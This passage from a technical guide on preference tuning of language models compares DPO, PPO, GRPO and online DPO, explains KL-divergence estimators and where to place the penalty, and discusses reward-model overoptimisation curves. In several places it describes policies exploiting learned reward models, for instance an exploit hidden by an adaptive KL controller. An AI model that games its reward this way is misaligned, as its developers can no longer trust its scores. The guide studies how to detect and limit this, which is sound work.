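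3. **Search learning rate and β together.** Try learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ with normalised β values of 2, 5 and 15. For 500-token responses, these correspond to 0.004, 0.01 and 0.03 on the summed loss. If the dataset is small, expect the best learning rate to be higher than in recipes with thousands of updates.

4. **Stop weak runs early if runs are expensive.** At the 19 GPU-hours per 60,000 pairs that Mahadik and colleagues needed, nine full runs on 20,000 pairs take under 60 GPU-hours, so finish them all. With 260,000 pairs, run all nine settings to 30% and complete only the best three. That costs about 4.8 full runs, or 500 GPU-hours instead of 945. Keep the learning-rate schedule of the full run, because a schedule that decays to zero at 30% is a different experiment.

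5. **Choose by generated responses.** Use at least two chat benchmarks, and check mathematics, knowledge and safety separately for losses against the SFT checkpoint. Reject any setting that scores below the checkpoint on something the project needs, even if its average is high.

6. **Log the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately.** Suppose the chosen responses' average falls from 0 to −0.02 per token while the rejected responses' falls to −0.3. Over 500 tokens, the chosen responses have lost 10 nats. If the generated text is still good, this may be harmless. If it has become repetitive or strange, lower the learning rate first, then try an SFT term with a coefficient between 0.1 and 1.

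7. **Extend the grid if the winner is at its edge, then repeat the top two settings with another seed.** If the difference between seeds is as large as the difference between settings, take the one with the lower KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint.

8. **Search again when the pairs change.** A new dataset, a different filter or a much longer run can each move the best setting. The old winner belongs in the new grid, but only as one candidate.

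## Choosing between the algorithms

Most teams choose between DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs and reinforcement learning against a reward model. Many papers compare the two, but they often change the data, the starting checkpoint or the source of the responses along with the algorithm, and these changes can affect the results more than the algorithm does.

### What the 2024 comparisons found

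*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared DPO and PPO using the same starting checkpoint, Tülu 2 13B, and the same labelled pairs. PPO's 13B reward model was trained on those pairs. The table gives averages over six categories of benchmarks, on which the starting checkpoint averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
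| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI-labelled) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspect scores | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Switching from the worst dataset to the best raised DPO's average score by 6.3 points, while switching from DPO to PPO raised the average by only 0.1 to 1.2. PPO's most consistent gain was in code, where it led on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. PPO also led by an average of 2.3 points in safety, but entirely because training on the Chatbot Arena votes made the DPO model much less safe. DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness.

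On Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a 70B reward model. (The paper's text reports DPO ahead at this size, but its table shows PPO ahead.) Adding extra mathematics and code prompts to the PPO run with the 70B reward model lowered the average to 58.9, below the SFT checkpoint's 61.3. A poor choice of prompts therefore lowered the average by 6.9 points, far more than the 1.7 points PPO had gained over DPO.

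*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger advantage for PPO with Llama 2 7B trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a model from the dataset's developers.

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that checkpoint | −4.19 | 55.4% |
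| DPO after more SFT, on SafeRLHF's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the first checkpoint | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after more SFT | 4.47 | 99.6% |

More SFT and cleaner pairs raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points, but no DPO run matched PPO on both measures. The scores come from the dataset developers' reward models, which may give higher scores to a policy trained against a similar reward model. The gap was smaller on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as judge. PPO won 42% and lost 30% of comparisons with DPO, and won 36% and lost 28% against iterative DPO.

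PPO also needed careful settings. With a batch size of 64, it reduced the share of introductory programming problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalised advantages and a larger batch raised that to 42.3%. At 7B, the tuned version solved 29.4%, slightly less than the 30.0% for SFT. The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases" therefore doesn't hold for code at this size.

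### Fresh responses matter more than the loss

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO trained on fresh responses from the policy and DPO didn't, so the results can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the sampling. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the loss and the sampling separately. All its chat runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score responses to 1,000 prompts from real users. DPO trained on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt.

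The DPO runs differed in how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generates responses. Offline DPO never did this, and online DPO did it at every step. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 27.8 |
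| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered less, and each led on one benchmark.

Fully online training may not be necessary. On mathematics, where a program checked the answers, DPO scored 58.9% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the weights used to generate responses were updated every 100 steps. Online DPO scored 58.7%, GRPO 58.1% and offline DPO 53.7%. On chat, updating them every 10 steps kept nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain but only about two-thirds of the Arena-Hard gain.

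This is the most relevant comparison for a team training a 7B model with a learned reward model, but it is a single study that tested only one policy. Both chat benchmarks use language models as judges, and the gain on AlpacaEval was more than twice the gain on Arena-Hard, so some of the improvement probably reflects the bias of one judge.

### Do the DPO variants differ?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models from 0.5B to 7B, using a shared codebase called OXRL. The training and test problems were school math word problems from GSM8K, and the preference pairs came from the models' own solutions.

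A separate experiment trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5B with five seeds each. If the tests were independent, comparing the 19 variants with DPO at the usual 5% threshold would carry about a 62% chance of at least one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

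This doesn't show that the variants are equally good. The best variant, ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, averaged 53.9%. With five runs each and a typical spread between seeds of about two points, a variant would need to lead by more than five points to pass the corrected test. The preprint claims enough statistical power to detect one-point differences, which can't be right with that much variation. Twelve variants also ended with identical training losses on all five seeds, so it is unclear what their seed-to-seed differences in accuracy measure.

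In the main comparison, SimPO ranked last at 1.5B and first at 7B. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching also accepts a correct number in another format.

| GSM8K accuracy | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
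| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | – | – |

With flexible matching, DPO is first at 7B and SimPO is fourth of the five, so SimPO's win under strict matching comes from formatting. Its lead over DPO under strict matching is only about one and a half standard errors on 1,319 test problems. A bug gave every seed the same data order, which leaves one effective run per method at 7B. SimPO's β of 0.1 was below the range given earlier for models of this size. At that β, a margin of 0.5 requires the chosen response to lead the rejected one by 5 nats per token.

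The 7B runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights), while the main runs on smaller models trained every weight. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3B. But every method tested at that size with flexible matching lowered accuracy, from 62.9% to 44.3% or less, so the check isn't very reassuring.

The study is a single-author preprint that uses no human preferences or learned reward model, and no online reinforcement learning above 1.5B parameters. Its GRPO runs set the KL coefficient to zero, so they can't show how an algorithm trades reward against drift. The study still gives a team good reason not to choose a loss based on results from a smaller model. Together with the near-equal scores that Dutulescu and colleagues found on Olmo 3 7B, it also supports starting with ordinary DPO and using the tuning budget for the learning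 rate and β.

### How much depends on the starting checkpoint

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), the starting checkpoint seems decisive for DPO. DPO starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct won 46.9% of comparisons with that model, while DPO starting from an SFT checkpoint won 82.0%.

The prompts came from HH-RLHF, but the training data contained no human preferences. GPT-5.1 wrote every chosen response, for either an adult or a child audience, and the rejected responses were samples from the Qwen policy. Training used LoRA. The table gives win rates against the original Instruct model, excluding ties, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging each pair of responses in both orders. In the reinforcement learning rows, the reward is the average of a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

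| | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-5.1's responses | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the Instruct model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| DPO from the SFT checkpoint | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from the Instruct model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint | 73.8% | 75.9% |

SFT accounts for most of the 82.0%. DPO added three points on Qwen and four on Gemma, but the confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

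DPO changed each model only slightly, probably because of the settings. β was 0.5, so a gap of 10 nats cuts a pair's weight in the standard loss to 0.007, and the learning rate was about 600 times lower than for SFT. In 43% of comparisons between Instruct and the DPO model trained from it, the judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped, which suggests that their responses were often similar. A better-tuned DPO run might have needed the SFT stage less.

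Xu and colleagues' results are better evidence that DPO depends on its starting checkpoint, since SFT on safe responses beforehand raised its safety rate by 16 points at 7B. PPO reached a 99.5% safety rate without that stage, although the stage made PPO more helpful too. If the chosen responses are worth imitating, fine-tuning on them before DPO is a sensible default. The final comparison then has to include the SFT-only model, to separate DPO's effect from that of SFT.

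### A decision guide

| Situation | Start with | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, little compute | DPO from an SFT checkpoint | Good for plain DPO over its variants, moderate for SFT first |
| Strong public reward model | DPO on fresh samples, or GRPO | Moderate: one direct comparison at 8B |
| Repeated rounds of labelling | Iterative DPO with updated labels | Moderate for fresh responses, weak for the schedule |
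| Several objectives at once | Reinforcement learning with a reward for each | Moderate for adding checkable tasks, weak otherwise |

**With fixed pairs and little compute**, DPO is the practical choice, because PPO's average advantage of 0.7 points on the same pairs rarely justifies the extra work. Improving the pairs will probably help more than switching to PPO. A team should skip the extra SFT stage on the chosen responses if it makes the checkpoint worse, as it did with Olmo 3.

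**A strong public reward model.** Once the reward model passes the tests on the policy's own responses, a team with working DPO code can make it online by adding a sampling step and refreshing the sampler's weights every 5 to 10 updates. GRPO is about as well supported as online DPO, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it as especially convenient with a shared reward model. PPO makes most sense for a team that already has a tuned implementation, since its gains over DPO in the 2024 studies don't show that it beats GRPO or online DPO.

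Iterative DPO suits projects in which people label new responses every few weeks, because each batch can go straight into training. Developers need to measure each objective separately between rounds. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the safety rate rose from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9% after the fourth, while helpfulness stayed near −3.

If a learned reward supplies the labels, it should be updated too. Wiliński and colleagues trained one policy against a fixed classifier that scored how closely a response resembled GPT-5.1's, and another against a classifier refitted during training. With the fixed classifier, average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the policy's win rate against the Instruct model was 58.1%. With the refitted classifier, length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. The classifier used only eight features, so a full reward model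 may need more frequent or less frequent updates.

When a team has several objectives, DPO requires it to settle the trade-off between them before training, because each pair needs a single label. If the team uses a separate reward for each objective, it can change the weights between runs without relabelling. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics problems, scored by a program, with chat prompts, scored by a reward model, in the same batches. This gave better average results than training on either alone, and better chat results than training on chat alone.

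The evidence is weaker when both objectives need learned rewards. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO did better than DPO on helpfulness and safety together, but those runs first merged the two labels into one preference, so they didn't test separate rewards. The weights on the two rewards therefore have to come from short trial runs that measure each objective separately.

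## Measuring and penalising KL divergence

A team needs to know how far the policy has moved from the reference model, whichever algorithm it chooses. Reinforcement learning also needs a penalty that limits this movement. Clipping can't replace the penalty because it only limits single updates, and hundreds of small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

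There are too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so teams estimate it from samples. For a response sampled from the policy, the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Lambert's sample code sums the log-probabilities of the generated tokens under each model and subtracts. In most libraries the generated sequence includes the prompt, so the code also needs a mask to exclude prompt and padding tokens.

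A single response gives a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. When the two models are close, the variance of the log-ratio is roughly twice the divergence. At a true divergence of 10 nats, estimates from single responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 4.5. At 1 nat, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and about one response in four gives a negative estimate, although KL divergence cannot be negative. Averaging 256 responses reduces the standard error at 10 nats to about 0.3, plus any error from differences between prompts.

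*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives a less noisy estimator of both the divergence and its gradient. The estimator still uses sampled responses, but at each position it replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This requires the probability of every vocabulary entry at every position. For a 100,000-entry vocabulary and a 500-token response, these probabilities take up about 200 MB per model at four bytes per number. Using this much memory is acceptable for an occasional measurement but awkward inside a training loop.

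### Nats per token and nats per response

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a divergence of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens is 10 nats per response. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 units of reward. If the code averages over tokens instead of summing, the penalty at the same β is only 0.001, which does little to stop the policy from drifting away from the reference model.

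Total KL divergence also depends on response length. If responses grow from 500 to 800 tokens with the same divergence per token, the total rises from 10 to 16 nats and the penalty from 0.5 to 0.8. A penalty summed over tokens therefore slightly discourages long responses, which partly offsets a reward model's bias towards them.

Two logging tools can report different per-token KL figures for the same responses, depending on how they average. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 5 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a log-ratio of 9 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.014 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.03. Logging nats per response alongside the mean length avoids the ambiguity.

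### Three estimators: k1, k2 and k3

Training code usually estimates the divergence token by token, with one of three formulas that John Schulman popularised in a blog post. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Take a vocabulary of only two tokens. The policy gives A 60% and B 40%, and the reference model gives them 30% and 70%.

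| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy samples A | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Policy samples B | −0.560 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.192 |

The true divergence is 0.192, so k1 and k3 are unbiased as values and k2 is about 8% too high. k1 swings between positive and negative, while k3 is never negative and here hardly varies, because it adds $u - 1$ to k1, a term that averages to zero. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that k3 was generally more accurate than k1 in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes. k2 was more accurate than k1 with few samples but less accurate with many, because of its bias.

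k3 can still produce spikes. If the policy samples a token to which it gives 0.1% and the reference model 50%, k3 is about 493. One such token in a batch can dominate the logged average.

### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

To penalise divergence, training needs the gradient of its expected value. The policy's weights affect that expectation in two ways. They change the estimate for a given response, and they change which responses the policy samples. For any estimator $k$,

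$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla k(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)].$$

If the code puts $k$ in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because it can't differentiate through sampling. If the code subtracts $k$ from the reward, the policy gradient includes only the second. An unbiased estimate of the KL value guarantees that the sum of the two terms is correct in expectation, but either term alone can still be wrong.

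The table gives the gradient with respect to A's logit in the two-token example. A positive number means the penalty pushes A's probability back down towards the reference model's 30%.

| | Policy gives A 60% | Policy gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.301 | 0.274 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.301 | 0.274 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.301 | 0.274 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.600 |
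| k3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.326 |

With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the policy gradient. The penalty therefore only adds noise, even though the code runs and the logs show a plausible divergence. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whose average is the correct gradient.

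k3 in the loss follows the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's tokens instead of the policy's. The two directions nearly agree when the models are close, as in the first column, and separate as the policy drifts. Tang and Munos call this penalty incidental. One can multiply the $u - 1$ term in k3 by any constant without biasing the value, but the gradient scales with that constant and vanishes when it is zero.

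k3 in the reward is worse than useless in the second column. The reference model gives B 70%, but the policy now samples it only 10% of the time. Whenever it does, k3 charges a penalty of 4.05, compared with 0.43 for A. The policy learns to sample B even less and moves further from the reference model.

In a whole response, an early token affects which tokens follow, and so affects their divergence too. Suppose four tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6. A correct token-level penalty in the loss weights each token by its own log-ratio. The gradient for the whole response weights each token by the sum from that point on, which gives 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The first token has a small log-ratio but leads the policy into text that is unlikely under the reference model. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for this effect, while no estimator in the loss does.

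### What happens in training runs

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest comparison of these options. It tests k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. It trains Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, using RLOO with five responses per prompt, a batch size of 256, a limit of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶.

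| | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Biased (zero on average) | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and figure caption conflict on whether it was stable at the values in between. Where training was stable, the results resembled those without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

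Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat k3 in the loss alone.

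This is good evidence for avoiding the two unstable combinations. The ranking of the two stable ones is less certain, because the same β may not constrain the policy equally in both. Checkpoints trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the starting model in forward KL, and a lower β improved results for both options, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the policy more. Tang and Munos compared the options at equal divergence on an 8B Llama 3 model, also on MATH, and found nearly the same reward for both. They saw a clear difference only when they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one. The two distributions start far apart in that setting, and k3 in the loss made little progress.

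All these rewards came from checking answers. In another test by Shah and colleagues, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a KL penalty did best, a result we shouldn't expect with a learned reward model. The gradient calculations don't depend on where the reward comes from, so the warning about k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward also applies to learned reward models, though the benefit of k1 in the reward may differ in size.

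The penalty also helped when the responses came from outdated weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle with the sampler 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. With a β of only 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

They recommend these settings for k1 in the reward:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| VeRL | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
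| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

Option names change between versions, so it is worth testing the KL penalty directly. The test is to load a checkpoint that is already several nats from the reference model, set every reward to zero and train for 20 steps. If the penalty works, the divergence falls.

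### GRPO needs a different placement

The advice to put k1 in the reward suits RLOO and PPO but not GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the penalty in the reward before that division, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried, from 1.7B to 30B parameters.

Suppose four responses earn the same score and have log-ratios of 8, 10, 10 and 12. At β = 0.05 the penalties are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. After normalisation the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the penalty alone produces a full-sized update. Dividing β by 100 gives the same advantages. Learned scores rarely tie, but a group with nearly equal scores behaves similarly.

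Yao and colleagues instead compute GRPO's advantage from the score alone, then subtract from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. On the 30B model, this beat putting the k3 estimator in the loss on all six mathematics benchmarks, measured by whether any of 16 attempts was correct. On the 4B model, it did better on only two of the six, so the evidence for using it near 7B is not yet strong.

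Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, instead keep the penalty on individual tokens in the loss. They argue that penalising a token for all later divergence doesn't help when reasoning traces are long and rewards are reliable. Neither condition holds for chat responses scored by a learned reward model. Their evidence is also indirect, because the methods they compare differ in more than the penalty. On question answering with a search engine, a method with a whole-response penalty scored 10.6%, against 31.2% for GRPO.

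For a first run with GRPO, k2 in the loss is a reasonable choice, since it is as simple as k3 and gives the correct token-level gradient. k3 in the loss is acceptable while the divergence stays small. For RLOO or PPO, the recommended choice is k1 in the reward. In every case, k1 or k3 is better to log than k2.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

With a fixed β, the final divergence depends on the reward model's scale, the learning rate and the length of the run. An adaptive controller reverses this. The team sets a target divergence, and the code raises β when the measured value is above the target and lowers it when it is below. A common rule is

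$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{target}}{\mathrm{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right).$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 14, the relative error of 0.4 exceeds the limit, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in 35 updates. The controller is therefore slow to correct a policy that drifts quickly, and it can overshoot once the divergence starts to fall.

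An adaptive β makes it easier to compare reward models with different score scales, because it brings the runs to a similar divergence. But if the policy finds an exploit that earns ever higher scores, β rises to compensate and the divergence plot stays flat, which hides the problem. Anyone using a controller should therefore plot β as well. A fixed β is easier to interpret in a first run, because the objective stays the same throughout. The KL budget determines the target divergence.

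### Moving the reference model

The reference model is usually the SFT checkpoint, but Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Replacing it with the current policy partway through a run resets the measured divergence to zero and lets the policy move further from the original reference. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty.

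A gentler version moves the reference model a little at a time. Zhang and Ba keep a running average of the policy's weights,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

and recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps. The moving anchor takes no more memory than a fixed one. On a 1.5B reasoning model, it raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. On the search task, a 3B model improved from 31.2% to 34.8%. Computing the penalty from the 32 most likely tokens at each position, instead of the sampled token alone, raised that to 42.3%, so the better estimator contributed more than the moving anchor.

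In both tasks, the reward comes from checkable answers. But with a learned reward model, a moving reference removes the protection the penalty is meant to provide, because it limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. It would also change little in a short run, since the SFT checkpoint would still make up 82% of the average after 200 steps at the recommended setting. As with iterative DPO, it is therefore better to keep the reference model fixed, or at least to keep measuring divergence from the SFT checkpoint.

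### Logging the divergence of a DPO run

The log-ratios that DPO computes during training come from the preference pairs, so they don't measure the KL divergence. For the pair traced through DPO training earlier, they ended at −5 for the chosen response and −35 for the rejected one, and their average of −20 gives no information about what the policy now generates. Switching to k3 only hides the problem, because the result is always positive and looks plausible. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction of the divergence when computed on tokens that the policy didn't generate.

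The remedy is to sample from saved checkpoints:

1. Set aside 256 prompts and use the same ones for every checkpoint, so that differences between prompts don't obscure the trend.
2. Generate one response to each at a temperature of 1.0, without top-p or top-k truncation, so that the samples come from the distribution being measured.
3. Compute the log-probabilities of each response under the checkpoint and under the SFT checkpoint with the same software and numerical precision, since the sampling engine's own values differ slightly.
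4. Add up the log-ratios over the response tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, and average over responses. Record the standard error and the mean length too.

With 500-token responses, generation takes under a minute at the speed assumed earlier for an eight-GPU node. Running the procedure on the SFT checkpoint should give a KL of zero. If it gives 0.5 nats, the two models are probably using different chat templates or precision, and every later measurement will contain the same error.

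## Setting the KL budget

The limit on KL divergence should be below the point where gold reward stops rising. Finding that point requires plotting gold reward against KL divergence.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold standard. That model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, with best-of-N and with PPO.

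Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. These formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small divergences.

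The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-N, $a - 2bd = 0$ gives $d = a/(2b)$ and a gain of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$ gives $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$ and a gain of $b\,d$.

With invented values of $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.01 when $d = 2.25$, or 5.1 nats. For reinforcement learning, invented values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$ give the same peak gain at $d = e^{1.4} = 4.06$, or 16.4 nats. Lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 would move the reinforcement learning peak to 55 nats. The peak's position is therefore very sensitive to the reward model, so a budget from another project is a poor guide.

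The height of the curve near its peak is much less sensitive. Substituting the peak back into the formulas gives the share of the maximum gain at any other divergence, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% | 400% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N: share of maximum gain | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning: share of maximum gain | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |

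If the formula holds, stopping a reinforcement learning run at half the KL divergence where the gain peaks gives up only 5% of that peak gain, which is the best argument for a cautious budget.

### What changes the curve

Larger reward models gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ fixed across reward-model sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the models grew. More preference data also helped, but $a$ and $b$ followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on 2,000 pairs for four epochs didn't help, whereas 8,000 different pairs did.

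Policy size mattered less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 1.2B and 6B policies, though the 6B policy gained less because it started from a higher score.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and PPO evidently makes more of them. So if the gold reward peaks at 5 nats under best-of-N, a PPO run shouldn't necessarily stop at 5 nats.

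Random error in the reward model can't explain why gold reward falls. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the gold reward's variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.67 points of gold reward on average, so gold reward rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Labeling new pairs sampled from a policy that has already drifted should therefore help more than relabeling the old ones.

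Retraining the reward model on such pairs should also raise the curve. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total $d$ with $k$ successive reward models would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gain, or 0.70 for two reward models in the invented example. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes each new reward model has the same $a$ and $b$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides some support for retraining in a 1B summarisation model. Ordinary PPO stagnated, while a run that retrained its reward model after 100,000 samples improved significantly from then on.

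### A penalty doesn't raise the curve

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which made the proxy more misleading. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

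If the result holds, a team can trace about the same curve by saving checkpoints along one run or by training at several values of β. A newer result suggests that the training path can affect true reward. As with iterative DPO, a run of $k$ stages that resets the reference model between stages should in theory match a single stage at β/$k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar proxy rewards for the two, but significantly higher true reward with resets. Checking a few points from a second run is therefore worthwhile before trusting a curve from one.

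### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 92,000 preference pairs, seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

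The win rate generally rose with KL divergence and then fell. At low β, most 6.9B runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. A team that saves only the final DPO checkpoint could therefore miss the best one.

IPO reached lower divergences at the same β and overoptimised less, with little or no decline at 6.9B. The 1B model overoptimised almost immediately. This effect of policy size differs from what Gao and colleagues found, probably because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

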